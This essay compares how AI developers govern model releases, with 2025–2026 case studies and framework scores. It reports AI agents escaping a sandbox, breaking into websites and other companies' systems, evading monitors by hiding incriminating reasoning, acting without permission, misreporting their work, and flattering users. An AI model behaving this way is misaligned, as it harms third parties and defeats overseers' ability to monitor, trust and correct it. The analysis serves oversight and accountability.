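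Anthropic does not have to publish a Risk Report with every launch, but when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks, for instance in the system card. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company broke an earlier form of this rule in the spring of 2026, because selected partners seem to have received Mythos Preview well before the analysis appeared. That argument depends largely on whether giving a model to a few partners counts as releasing it. The current rule refers to public deployment, so it appears to allow partners to have access before the analysis is published.

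### Models that only staff use

A procedure that applies only at launch would not cover models that a developer keeps for its own staff. Anthropic includes an internal model in its Risk Reports if the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those the reports already cover. At a minimum, this includes any model that does large-scale research on its own. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that it is using such a model. The next Risk Report must also review how the company decided to deploy the model internally. The public may therefore learn about the model only after staff have begun to rely on it.

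Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 disclosed a system called Model 2, which the company had no plans to release and described as one of many exploratory versions. Staff used it "heavily" for coding, generating data and autonomous tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The company was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. It raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

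In such a case there is no launch to stop. The important decision is whether staff may use the model and for what, and the same two executives have final authority over it. Mowshowitz notes that the trust could have requested an external review of the August report but had not, and thinks it should next time.

The report also disclosed failures that would make any review of internal use less reliable. During one evaluation, a model had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and broke into real websites on three occasions. Anthropic noticed only when OpenAI's troubles prompted it to search its records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on conversations with its contractors. Anthropic deserves credit for choosing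 to publish all this, but executives cannot properly approve internal use if they do not know which protections are switched on.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers an agent that only staff use if the agent is substantially more capable than earlier systems. A model rated High for hacking needs safeguards against its own misconduct before large-scale internal use. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to internal models only in some cases, and only to the risk that they will get around human oversight.

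| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Safety staff, then the Safety Advisory Group | In-house experts, with comments from colleagues |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who can overrule them | The board | The board and the trust must approve if the case depends on marginal risk |
| Is internal use covered? | Yes, for much more capable agents and for models at the Critical level | Yes, for models with significantly greater risks, partly in retrospect |
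| What the company publishes | Test results, reasons for release and, above the High level, safeguards | System cards, and Risk Reports every three to six months |

### A narrow crossing

A hypothetical case shows how much the two procedures can differ. Suppose a developer is three weeks from launching Heron, a model that may be just capable enough to replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon. Staff decided beforehand that a score of 70 on an automated test would be a warning sign, and Heron scored 72. Three of five outside biologists think Heron can replace those experts, while two think it still makes too many mistakes.

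At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group receives the score and asks for the biologists' opinions as part of a deep dive. It concludes that Heron has reached the Critical level for biology. If the leaders accept this finding, OpenAI must halt both the launch and further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model. The leaders could avoid this without openly breaking the framework by siding with the two doubtful biologists and rejecting the finding, or by quickly writing a safeguards standard that the company's existing protections almost meet. The board could reverse either decision.

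At Anthropic, the experts reach the same conclusion about Heron, but the company's policy requires much less in response. Anthropic must extend its existing protections against biological misuse to a wider range of requests, identify the most worrying routes to a new weapon, and advise policymakers on how to detect them. It recommends a far tougher standard for the whole industry, under which even a well-funded group would be unlikely to get round the filters or steal the model, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone. The duties to delay a release do not apply either, because Heron cannot automate AI research. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could still postpone the launch, but if they go ahead, they must explain in a Risk Report why the benefits justify the danger.

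OpenAI's rule would restrain the company more if its leaders applied it honestly, but it also gives them a much stronger reason to decide that a borderline model has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic loses little by admitting that a model has narrowly crossed the threshold, which should make it more candid in its findings, but the admission restrains the company less.

The wording may matter less in practice than this comparison suggests. Mowshowitz still takes the companies' thresholds seriously, but no longer literally. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects the developer to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. If a model is plainly dangerous but below the threshold, he expects the developer to act as if it had crossed. If he is right, whether Heron was released would depend mainly on how dangerous the leaders thought it was. The framework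 would require them to look at the evidence and explain themselves, but it would seldom force a decision they disagreed with.

### Other developers

Under Microsoft's 2025 framework, executive officers or their delegates made the final decision after receiving a recommendation from staff. Google DeepMind's framework of the same year required a safety case, a structured argument that a model's risks are acceptable, for any model that passed one of the framework's thresholds. The model could not be released generally until what the company called the appropriate corporate governance function found the safety case adequate. Meta committed not to release a model at its High level of risk and to stop developing one at its Critical level. Like OpenAI, Meta itself decided which level a model had reached.

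It is less clear whether xAI has a separate safety body to make a recommendation. Mowshowitz recalls its founder, Elon Musk, saying in 2026 that the company had no safety department because everyone was responsible for safety. If so, nobody there has the specific job of objecting to a launch.

The documents do not allow a comparison with the best-known Chinese developers. By December 2025, DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither signed the commitments made at the Seoul summit nor published a framework. Two other Chinese companies, Zhipu AI and Minimax, had signed the commitments but not yet published a framework. All four companies may well have internal procedures for approving a release, but outsiders cannot read them.

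Stelling and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of the published documents, scoring twelve frameworks in December 2025. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, grouped under four equally weighted headings, including governance. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0%, if it did not mention the practice, to 100%, if it described the practice to the highest standard. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". One researcher gave the first governance scores, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

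| Company | Governance score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Meta | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 20% |
| Median of all twelve | 20% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 75% | 54% |

The governance criteria covered who makes decisions, who advises and challenges them, audit, board oversight, company culture and openness. The researchers found that most frameworks qualify important actions, such as pausing development, with phrases like "as appropriate", and do not make clear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. Only Anthropic described an executive in charge of risk in any detail, and it scored 75% on that criterion. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each mentioned a similar role and scored 25%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit.

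The last row of the table shows the score a company could get by copying its peers' best practice on each criterion. For governance, that score is nearly four times the median, and the gap between the two is the largest of the four headings. A company does not need a scientific breakthrough to state who can block a release, so it is hard to blame the low scores on the immaturity of AI safety research.

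The scores are an imperfect guide even to the documents. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since completely rewritten. SaferAI carried out the study and had also helped write G42's framework, which came second for governance with 38%. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether the scoring was too generous.

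A more serious problem is that a company may not follow its framework. xAI had promised to share its safety test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, a report much like a system card. Conversely, a company with strong but unpublished procedures would score badly. Google DeepMind and Meta score almost the same in this study, but AI Lab Watch, an assessment that looked beyond the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

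The scoring also rewards a company for having a procedure, whether or not the procedure is any good. A developer could earn high marks for outside audits by an incompetent auditor, or for detailed thresholds set too high to catch a dangerous model. It would also earn marks for giving a safety officer a clear written veto, even if everyone in the company knew that using it would end the officer's career.

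## What happened when safety findings met launch dates

Since 2024, outsiders have been able to follow about ten decisions in which a developer weighed a safety concern against a launch or a large training run. In two, OpenAI released a model despite problems its own staff had noticed. In most of the others, the developer held something back. A delay alone is weak evidence that a safety standard constrained the developer, because developers also delay models when they are short of computing power, afraid of lawsuits or under pressure from a government.

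### GPT-4o, released twice

OpenAI announced GPT-4o, then its new flagship model, on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's developer conference. The launch was the first big test of the company's *Preparedness Framework*, then five months old. In July, The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. The company had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to launch. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

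OpenAI does not seem to have broken its written rule. Goldman and Kahn (2025) recall in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company had earlier ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, and it rated GPT-4o medium. The Wall Street Journal later reported that a further analysis, finished after the launch, had put the model above OpenAI's internal limit for persuasion. If that is right, the rule failed because staff had no time to check the measurement it relied on. A rule that forbids release after a bad test result does not stop leaders from shortening the test. With a few more weeks of testing, OpenAI would have lost its chance to launch before Google, which is probably the main reason it didn't take them.

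The second case was an update to the same model, GPT-4o. On 25 April 2025, ChatGPT users began receiving a version that praised poor ideas and encouraged people in their anger and doubts. OpenAI had already told trainers, in its rules for model behaviour, to avoid flattery, but none of its launch tests measured it. By OpenAI's account, the results of the automated tests and of a trial with a small share of users looked good, though some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it because the users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. According to The New York Times, those users were also more likely to return to ChatGPT every day.

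The trial measured whether people enjoyed the model, and people enjoy flattery, so it could not have detected the problem that the testers sensed. But the testers had only a vague impression, while the trial had produced firm numbers, and a reasonable manager might have gone with the numbers.

OpenAI began withdrawing the update after three days. This is poor evidence that its standards worked, since users were mocking the model in public and the company could easily return to the previous version. But the episode led OpenAI to promise that problems with a model's behaviour could block future launches even when user metrics looked good.

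### Restricted releases in early 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI indefinitely halted an "adult mode" for sexually explicit chats, saying it wanted to study how intimate conversations with AI affect people. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot*, which summarises a Financial Times report, says that employees and investors had worried about risks to minors, emotional dependence, and whether the product suited the company's mission. OpenAI had already delayed the release while people at the company argued about dropping it. Its framework for catastrophic risks doesn't cover erotic chat, so employees had no threshold to cite. Investors shared their concerns, and outsiders can't tell which group had more influence.

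That spring, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partner companies, including Apple. MacRumors (2026) attributes the restriction to the model's ability to exploit security flaws as well as find them. The partners could use it to repair their own software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic released a safer version in June. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, as saying at the time that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

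The delay requirements in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* concern automated AI research, so they would not have forced the company to hold back a model for its hacking skills. Its leaders chose to do so, and gave up general sales of their most capable model for some months. They may have lost less revenue than it appears. A new and very large model is expensive to run, and a developer without enough chips to serve everyone loses little revenue by serving only a few customers. Anthropic also had reason to fear lawsuits if criminals used its product to break into a bank. And a model described as too dangerous for general sale appeals to the security departments that were allowed to buy it. These incentives don't show that the safety concern was insincere, but withholding the model may have cost Anthropic much less than withholding its best product would cost an ordinary company.

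Sometimes the government asks a company to restrict a launch. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with customer-by-customer approval, because of security concerns. If nobody had reported the request, outsiders would probably have credited any staggered launch to OpenAI's safety team.

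### The August pause

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company nobody had told OpenAI's models to target.

OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided job by job what could resume. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company would first use smaller runs to check how the models behaved and whether the new safeguards worked. It moved safety and alignment work to more secure systems before other research. It also deactivated an unreleased model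 that had played a key role in the July attack, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI's published standard, the *Preparedness Framework*, explains only part of what the company did. No capability threshold required the first pause, which began before staff concluded on the night of 6 August that they could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra. After that finding, the framework required stronger safeguards during Astra's development, and the runs that OpenAI held back longest were for future versions of Astra. Even so, OpenAI attributed the hold mainly to new security and alignment requirements, and said it needed an approach that went beyond the framework, which it was already rewriting.

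OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the pause, saying that the company had always promised to act if capabilities advanced faster than safety. OpenAI has not said how it made the decision or whether anyone opposed it.

OpenAI says the security work involved "great cost and delays to frontier research". It kept selling existing models during its pause in model training, and accounts differ on how much it paused. Reuters reporter Seetharaman wrote that OpenAI had paused much of its model development, while the company spoke of "certain frontier training". Altman said he still expected a new model soon and that the pause would affect later releases, according to 刘 (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai.

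According to the same article, OpenAI's revenue in the three months to June was $6.7 billion, well below the $11.5 billion or more that Anthropic reported. OpenAI's operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, or roughly $950 million a week. The pause did not cause those losses, but they gave him a strong reason to keep the company's research going.

Several other motives could explain the pause. Just over a week earlier, as TechSpot noted, Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that failed to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public and faced a voluntary federal review of new models. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but that more of its researchers would have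 left without a pause. If he is right about the departures, the staff restrained the company partly through the threat of leaving.

Some online commenters wondered whether "paused for safety" might become the standard excuse for a training run that was going badly. Liu notes in the Yicai article that outsiders would struggle to tell such an excuse from a real safety pause. The restart on 28 August counts slightly against the commenters' theory, although a company could use a pause to repair a poor run as well as to improve its security.

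The first two weeks look like what almost any company would do after its software had broken into another firm. The legal risk alone would give it reason to prevent a second break-in. The longer hold on the largest run is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI had by then resumed some of its research under tighter controls and could have argued that those controls were enough.

Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. On 14 August the company said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Those safeguards may have been better than OpenAI's. But the two developers had similar problems and similar kinds of framework, and within days they had reached opposite conclusions about whether to pause. The frameworks evidently left that question, the most important one, to the companies'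 leaders.

### The conditions on Astra's release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical and two days after confirming that it was. *Path to Astra* presents the judgment that the safeguards were sufficient as OpenAI's own, without separating the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation from the leaders' decision.

The company attached several conditions to the release:

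- A small group of testers got the most advanced hacking functions first. Access would then widen to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.
- Accounts that OpenAI considered higher risk received a version of the model's behaviour that refuses a broader range of requests.
- Whenever a customer's task involved tools, monitors checked the model's reasoning and actions and could stop the task.
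- Selected organisations received the model before ordinary paying customers, who had to wait a few days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

The monitoring used computing power and risked halting legitimate work. A company unconcerned with safety would seem to have little reason to pay for monitors that interrupt its own customers, unless it expected a disaster or a ban without them.

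There were also good reasons for confidence in the model. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, monitors raised about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra as for its predecessor. But monitoring, one of the safeguards on which the release depended, had become less reliable with Astra. The model could sometimes evade it in tests, partly because it was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI disclosed this on launch day and said that it took the trend seriously, but released the model anyway.

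The Critical rating affected the timing of Astra's release, who could use the model's most dangerous abilities, and how closely OpenAI monitored it, but it didn't stop the release. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to proceed. The company said Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative. Semafor also compared the phased rollout with Anthropic's handling of Mythos. Giving defenders the most dangerous abilities first was no longer unusual by September, so OpenAI may have lost less by doing so than Anthropic had in the spring.

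### September: an abandoned run and an abandoned model

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around its sandbox's network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot service. Monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a human team received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than the earlier ones, but five days later it halted training, testing and all tool use for its latest models. ChatGPT and its developer service continued as usual.

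This time the company also abandoned the training run. It said it would start a new one with more alignment training, so it lost at least some of the computing work it had already done. The response was harsher than in August although the incident was milder, which suggests that OpenAI had become stricter. But an engineer might have abandoned the run anyway, because the agent had attempted this sort of escape even though the training process already penalised it, so the training wasn't working as intended.

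The timing of OpenAI's training pause also invites some suspicion. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed it was reviewing several incidents from the summer, in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. Lawmakers were pressing developers to slow down, but President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI said it expected to have to pause again.

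On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. However, Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, for The Wall Street Journal, that researchers had raised concerns during testing and that the model had got worse in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools even when doing so might be unsafe.

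Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users about its work. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quotes her as saying that the bar is "extremely high" for models the company ships to users. OpenAI did not publish the score the model needed, so outsiders can't check how far it fell short. The company also did not say that the model had crossed a new threshold for catastrophic risk. The standard that blocked it seems to have been one for ordinary conduct, much closer to the promise OpenAI made after the flattery episode than to the *Preparedness Framework*.

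OpenAI cancelled a product at an awkward moment. Its annual developer conference was the next day, with Altman due to give the main speech, and other AI executives were to meet the president in Washington. On the day of the cancellation, Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model for office work and programming (吕, 2026, *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*).

OpenAI's commercial loss was probably moderate, perhaps a month or two of sales of a somewhat better model. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press story, describes the decision as a delay, whereas Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, and the Journal describe a cancellation. The difference matters less because OpenAI planned to put its effort into later, more capable models, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

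This case is the best evidence here that a safety finding can change a launch decision, though a purely commercial company might also have hesitated. Businesses won't trust an agent with their files if it exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. After a summer of such incidents, another one involving a customer could have been very expensive. Still, OpenAI had sold models with serious faults before, and this one was more capable than its existing ones.

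That same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledged that the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases.

### Moonshot gives up some hacking skill

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

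Developers rarely report how much a safety measure reduced a model's abilities, but Moonshot did. The score rose by 48 points over the previous model, instead of the 57.5 it would have risen without the removal, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. The new model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

Moonshot had a particular reason to work on the training data, since it planned to publish the model's weights, and monitors and account checks like Astra's are useless once anyone can download the model. It published the weights on 4 November. It isn't clear what internal standard, if any, called for the removal or who at the company approved it. Moonshot may have wanted to reassure regulators or foreign customers, and few of its ordinary users will miss the lost skill.

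### The decisions compared

| Decision | Safety concern | Did a published rule require restraint? | Main cost | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o released, May 2024 | Too little time for tests | No, the model was rated medium | None to OpenAI at launch | Google's conference the next day |
| GPT-4o update released, then withdrawn, April 2025 | Testers felt it was off | There was a rule against flattery but no test for it | Embarrassment | Users' ratings, then their complaints |
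| Adult mode halted, March 2026 | Risks to minors, emotional dependence | No | A new product | Investors' worries |
| Mythos Preview restricted, spring 2026 | Could exploit security flaws | No | Months of general sales | Scarce computing power, liability, publicity |
| Training paused, July and August 2026 | Models attacked another company | Only in part | Delayed research and later releases | Liability, lawmakers, staff leaving |
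| Astra released with conditions, September 2026 | Critical hacking ability | Yes, it required safeguards | Several weeks, monitoring, friction for users | Liability, government scrutiny |
| Training run abandoned, September 2026 | Agent got round its sandbox | No clear rule | Computing power already spent | A faulty run, lawmakers |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September 2026 | Deception, exceeding instructions | OpenAI had a bar but published no score | A month or two of sales | Customers' distrust, a better model on the way |
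| Attack material cut from Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Help for hackers | None known | 9.5 points on a hacking test | Regulators, little demand for the skill |

Only Astra's release clearly followed the procedure in a published framework. In the other cases of restraint, the developer went beyond its written rules or acted where it had none. This is more encouraging about the leaders' attitudes in 2026 than about the standards, because a company that holds back a model out of its leaders' worry breaks no promise if it stops doing so when they worry less.

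All of OpenAI's major acts of restraint over dangerous models came within about three months of the Hugging Face incident, while journalists and politicians were watching closely. They don't show whether the company would do the same under less scrutiny.

### The cases nobody sees

A developer usually has good reasons to publicise a delay. OpenAI gave Axios the news about slowing Astra first, and Jain gave interviews about GPT-6.1 Astra. Caution reassures regulators and helps explain to investors why a product is late. But a company gains nothing by announcing that its safety staff objected to a launch and its leaders went ahead.

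An invented example shows how misleading the public record could be. Suppose safety staff raise serious objections before 20 launches, and leaders delay five of them and overrule the staff on the other 15. Four of the delays become public, but only one of the overrulings does. An outsider who sees four delays in five known cases may conclude that the staff win 80% of the time, when they actually win 25%.

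The distortion depends on how much more likely a delay is to become public than a decision to overrule safety staff. In the example, a delay is 12 times as likely to become public (80% against about 6.7%). The true odds of a delay are one to three, and multiplying by 12 gives the four-to-one odds that the outsider sees. Anyone using the public record to estimate how often safety staff prevail has to guess that multiplier, and nobody has a good way to do so.

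Counting only the launches that staff objected to can overstate how often their concerns hold back a launch. Suppose a company held back five of the 20 launches its safety staff objected to, or 25%. If the staff also had serious doubts about ten other launches but did not object, the company held back only five of 30 doubtful launches, or 17%. A developer can also prevent objections by giving staff too little time to find problems, which may have happened with GPT-4o in 2024.

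But the public also doesn't see some of the restraint. If the company had quietly dropped ten more products early on because the safety team raised concerns, the total would be 15 out of 40, or 38%. The public record could understate safety teams' influence as easily as it overstates it.

The two known releases that went ahead despite warnings became public in ways that would not expose most others. Staff told reporters about the rushed tests of GPT-4o, and the flattering update affected so many people that its fault was obvious within days. A model that gave one terrorist useful advice about a virus would behave normally for everyone else, and users could not tell from their own conversations that a biologist had warned against releasing it. The frameworks mainly cover such rare, severe harms, and overruled warnings about them are the most likely to stay hidden.

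Even voluntary disclosures can come too late for anyone judging a launch. OpenAI revealed on 25 September that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites over the summer. Someone deciding on 3 September whether the August pause had been long enough would not have known this. It is unclear how much the company itself knew by then.

Both known cases of a developer overruling its staff happened at OpenAI, but that doesn't show that OpenAI does this more often than other developers. It may have more former employees who talk to journalists, and it published a frank account of the flattery episode. A developer that never admits such mistakes would have a better public record even if it overruled its staff just as often.

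The public cases support the limited conclusion that commercial pressure does not always prevail over a safety finding, since OpenAI cancelled a more capable model shortly before its launch. This one example is almost no evidence about whether commercial pressure usually prevails.

To judge whether safety findings constrain launches, outsiders would need to know about every serious objection and how leaders responded, including objections to launches that went ahead. The safety documents that OpenAI now wants for each large training run could supply part of this record if they included staff objections and the company kept them for both the runs it continued and those it stopped.

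## How companies change their own standards

A developer that finds a safety rule too expensive can rewrite it and comply with the new version rather than break the old one. Laws that require developers to publish a safety framework leave most of its contents to them, so companies usually write the rules they must obey.

Companies cannot avoid rewriting some of their standards. The first frameworks date from 2023, when most models could do little more than chat, and companies had to guess what a dangerous model would look like and which protections would work. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a revision corrects a wrong guess or weakens a commitment.

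### Who may amend a framework

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust has no veto over amendments, and the two executives who propose them also make release decisions under the policy. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and list the differences in a changelog.

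OpenAI approves changes to its *Preparedness Framework* much as it approves launches. The Safety Advisory Group only makes a recommendation, and the chief executive can adopt the change without the board's prior consent. OpenAI promises to review the document at least once a year.

The procedure for changing the *Frontier Governance Framework* involves more people. The Safety Advisory Group, several heads of department and the company's executives can all propose changes, and the legal department decides which changes are required. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which may or may not include the power to reject them. OpenAI must publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days of making them, so it could loosen a rule and release a model under the new rule before telling the public.

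A company can also change its practice without changing its written policy. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced some test tasks specified in its policy with others it thought better, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. It had also finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. Anthropic said the short deadline had led to rushed testing, which is plausible, but the company had already missed the deadline when the next version of its policy extended it to six months.

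### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI's original framework graded each model low, medium, high or critical, and allowed release only if the grade with safeguards in place was medium or lower. The April 2025 version dropped the two lower grades. OpenAI can now release a model at the high level if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

Goldman and Kahn contrast this with the company's earlier refusal to release anything above medium risk. The change was smaller than that contrast suggests, because the old limit applied to a model with its safeguards, while the new levels describe what it can do without them. A model rated High today might have passed as medium before. OpenAI called its old method of rerunning capability tests on a model with safeguards in place "flawed", and now examines each safeguard separately. OpenAI did give up a fixed ceiling, since the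 company itself decides which safeguards are sufficient.

The revision also removed persuasion from the dangers the framework covers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes the old Critical threshold, for content that could "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their interests. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm and needed society-wide solutions. Mowshowitz was unconvinced, and reports that an evaluation by o3, an OpenAI model, recommended reinstating persuasion at least as a research category. A safety researcher outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion was hard to test before release and that terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with it.

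That is a fair argument, but removing the persuasion category looks worse because GPT-4o had reportedly exceeded OpenAI's internal limit for persuasion after its rushed launch in 2024.

Google DeepMind moved the other way in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation. OpenAI brought the subject back into its own rules in May 2026 with the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote partly to satisfy a European code of practice. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation in the framework as exploratory and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests before it.

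Other parts of the April 2025 revision drew mixed reviews. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy overall to see the update but objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (those given further training for a particular purpose). ailabwatch thought the new treatment of misaligned models inside the company was much better than the old framework's single sentence on alignment.

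### The clause on rivals

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced the framework's most disputed addition, under which the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

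Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that the clause showed that competitive pressure, not safety, governed the company's decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, said the race to the bottom was speeding up.

The requirement to stay ahead of the rival partly answers them. Suppose protections could be scored out of 100, and OpenAI scored 80 while a reckless rival scored 30. OpenAI could drop to 31 but no further. If the rival had adopted the same clause, it could not use OpenAI's drop to justify going lower, because OpenAI would still be more careful. The clause therefore prevents companies from endlessly lowering their protections in response to each other, but it lets the most careless developer of a dangerous model set the minimum for everyone else.

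Anthropic's policy contained a similar escape clause. According to GovAI, the 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this to cover any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. By May 2025 the clause was in a footnote, where Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act, but did not promise to stay safer than the rival.

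### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Under the May 2025 version of the commitment, if a model needed stronger security than Anthropic had in place, the company would not train another model as capable until it had that security. If temporary protections also failed, it would withdraw the released model or delete the weights.

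Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed these duties. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and most of the demanding protections are among the recommendations. It kept the protections it had already built. It replaced the general commitment to pause with regular Risk Reports, a public roadmap of safety goals that it does not regard as binding, and narrow duties to delay that depend on competitors.

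Anthropic gave several reasons for changing its standards. It said its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, but a long laboratory trial gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. It also said that the federal government had done little about AI safety, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the protections needed at higher levels. The research organisation RAND describes its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

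Competition was the other reason. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI adds that the old policy discouraged honesty, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force a very expensive pause.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every developer's safety promises worthless. In GovAI's analysis, two researchers write that they started out rather negative but became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they noted that the escape clause had always made the commitment conditional. They still faulted Anthropic for letting people believe the commitment was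 binding.

This defence supports much of the critics' case. If well-informed readers never expected a pause, the promise reassured the public for more than two years without doing much to make Anthropic stop. Still, Anthropic says its staff built better filters against biological weapons because the policy made such protections a condition of launch. The threat of a pause can change a company's behaviour even if no pause happens. Anthropic hopes its roadmap will create similar pressure, but missing a goal would only embarrass the company.

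On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to write a detailed case that it had reduced the risk from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Two weeks later, Anthropic abolished the threshold in version 3.0. By then, however, it had voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of what the required case would have addressed.

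Anthropic made an earlier revision even closer to the time when a rule would take effect. Version 2.2, dated 14 May 2025, excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from a security standard that the company first applied that same month. These insiders included employees with continuing access to the systems that handle model weights. Anthropic argued that the relevant biological danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft.

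### Thresholds that moved

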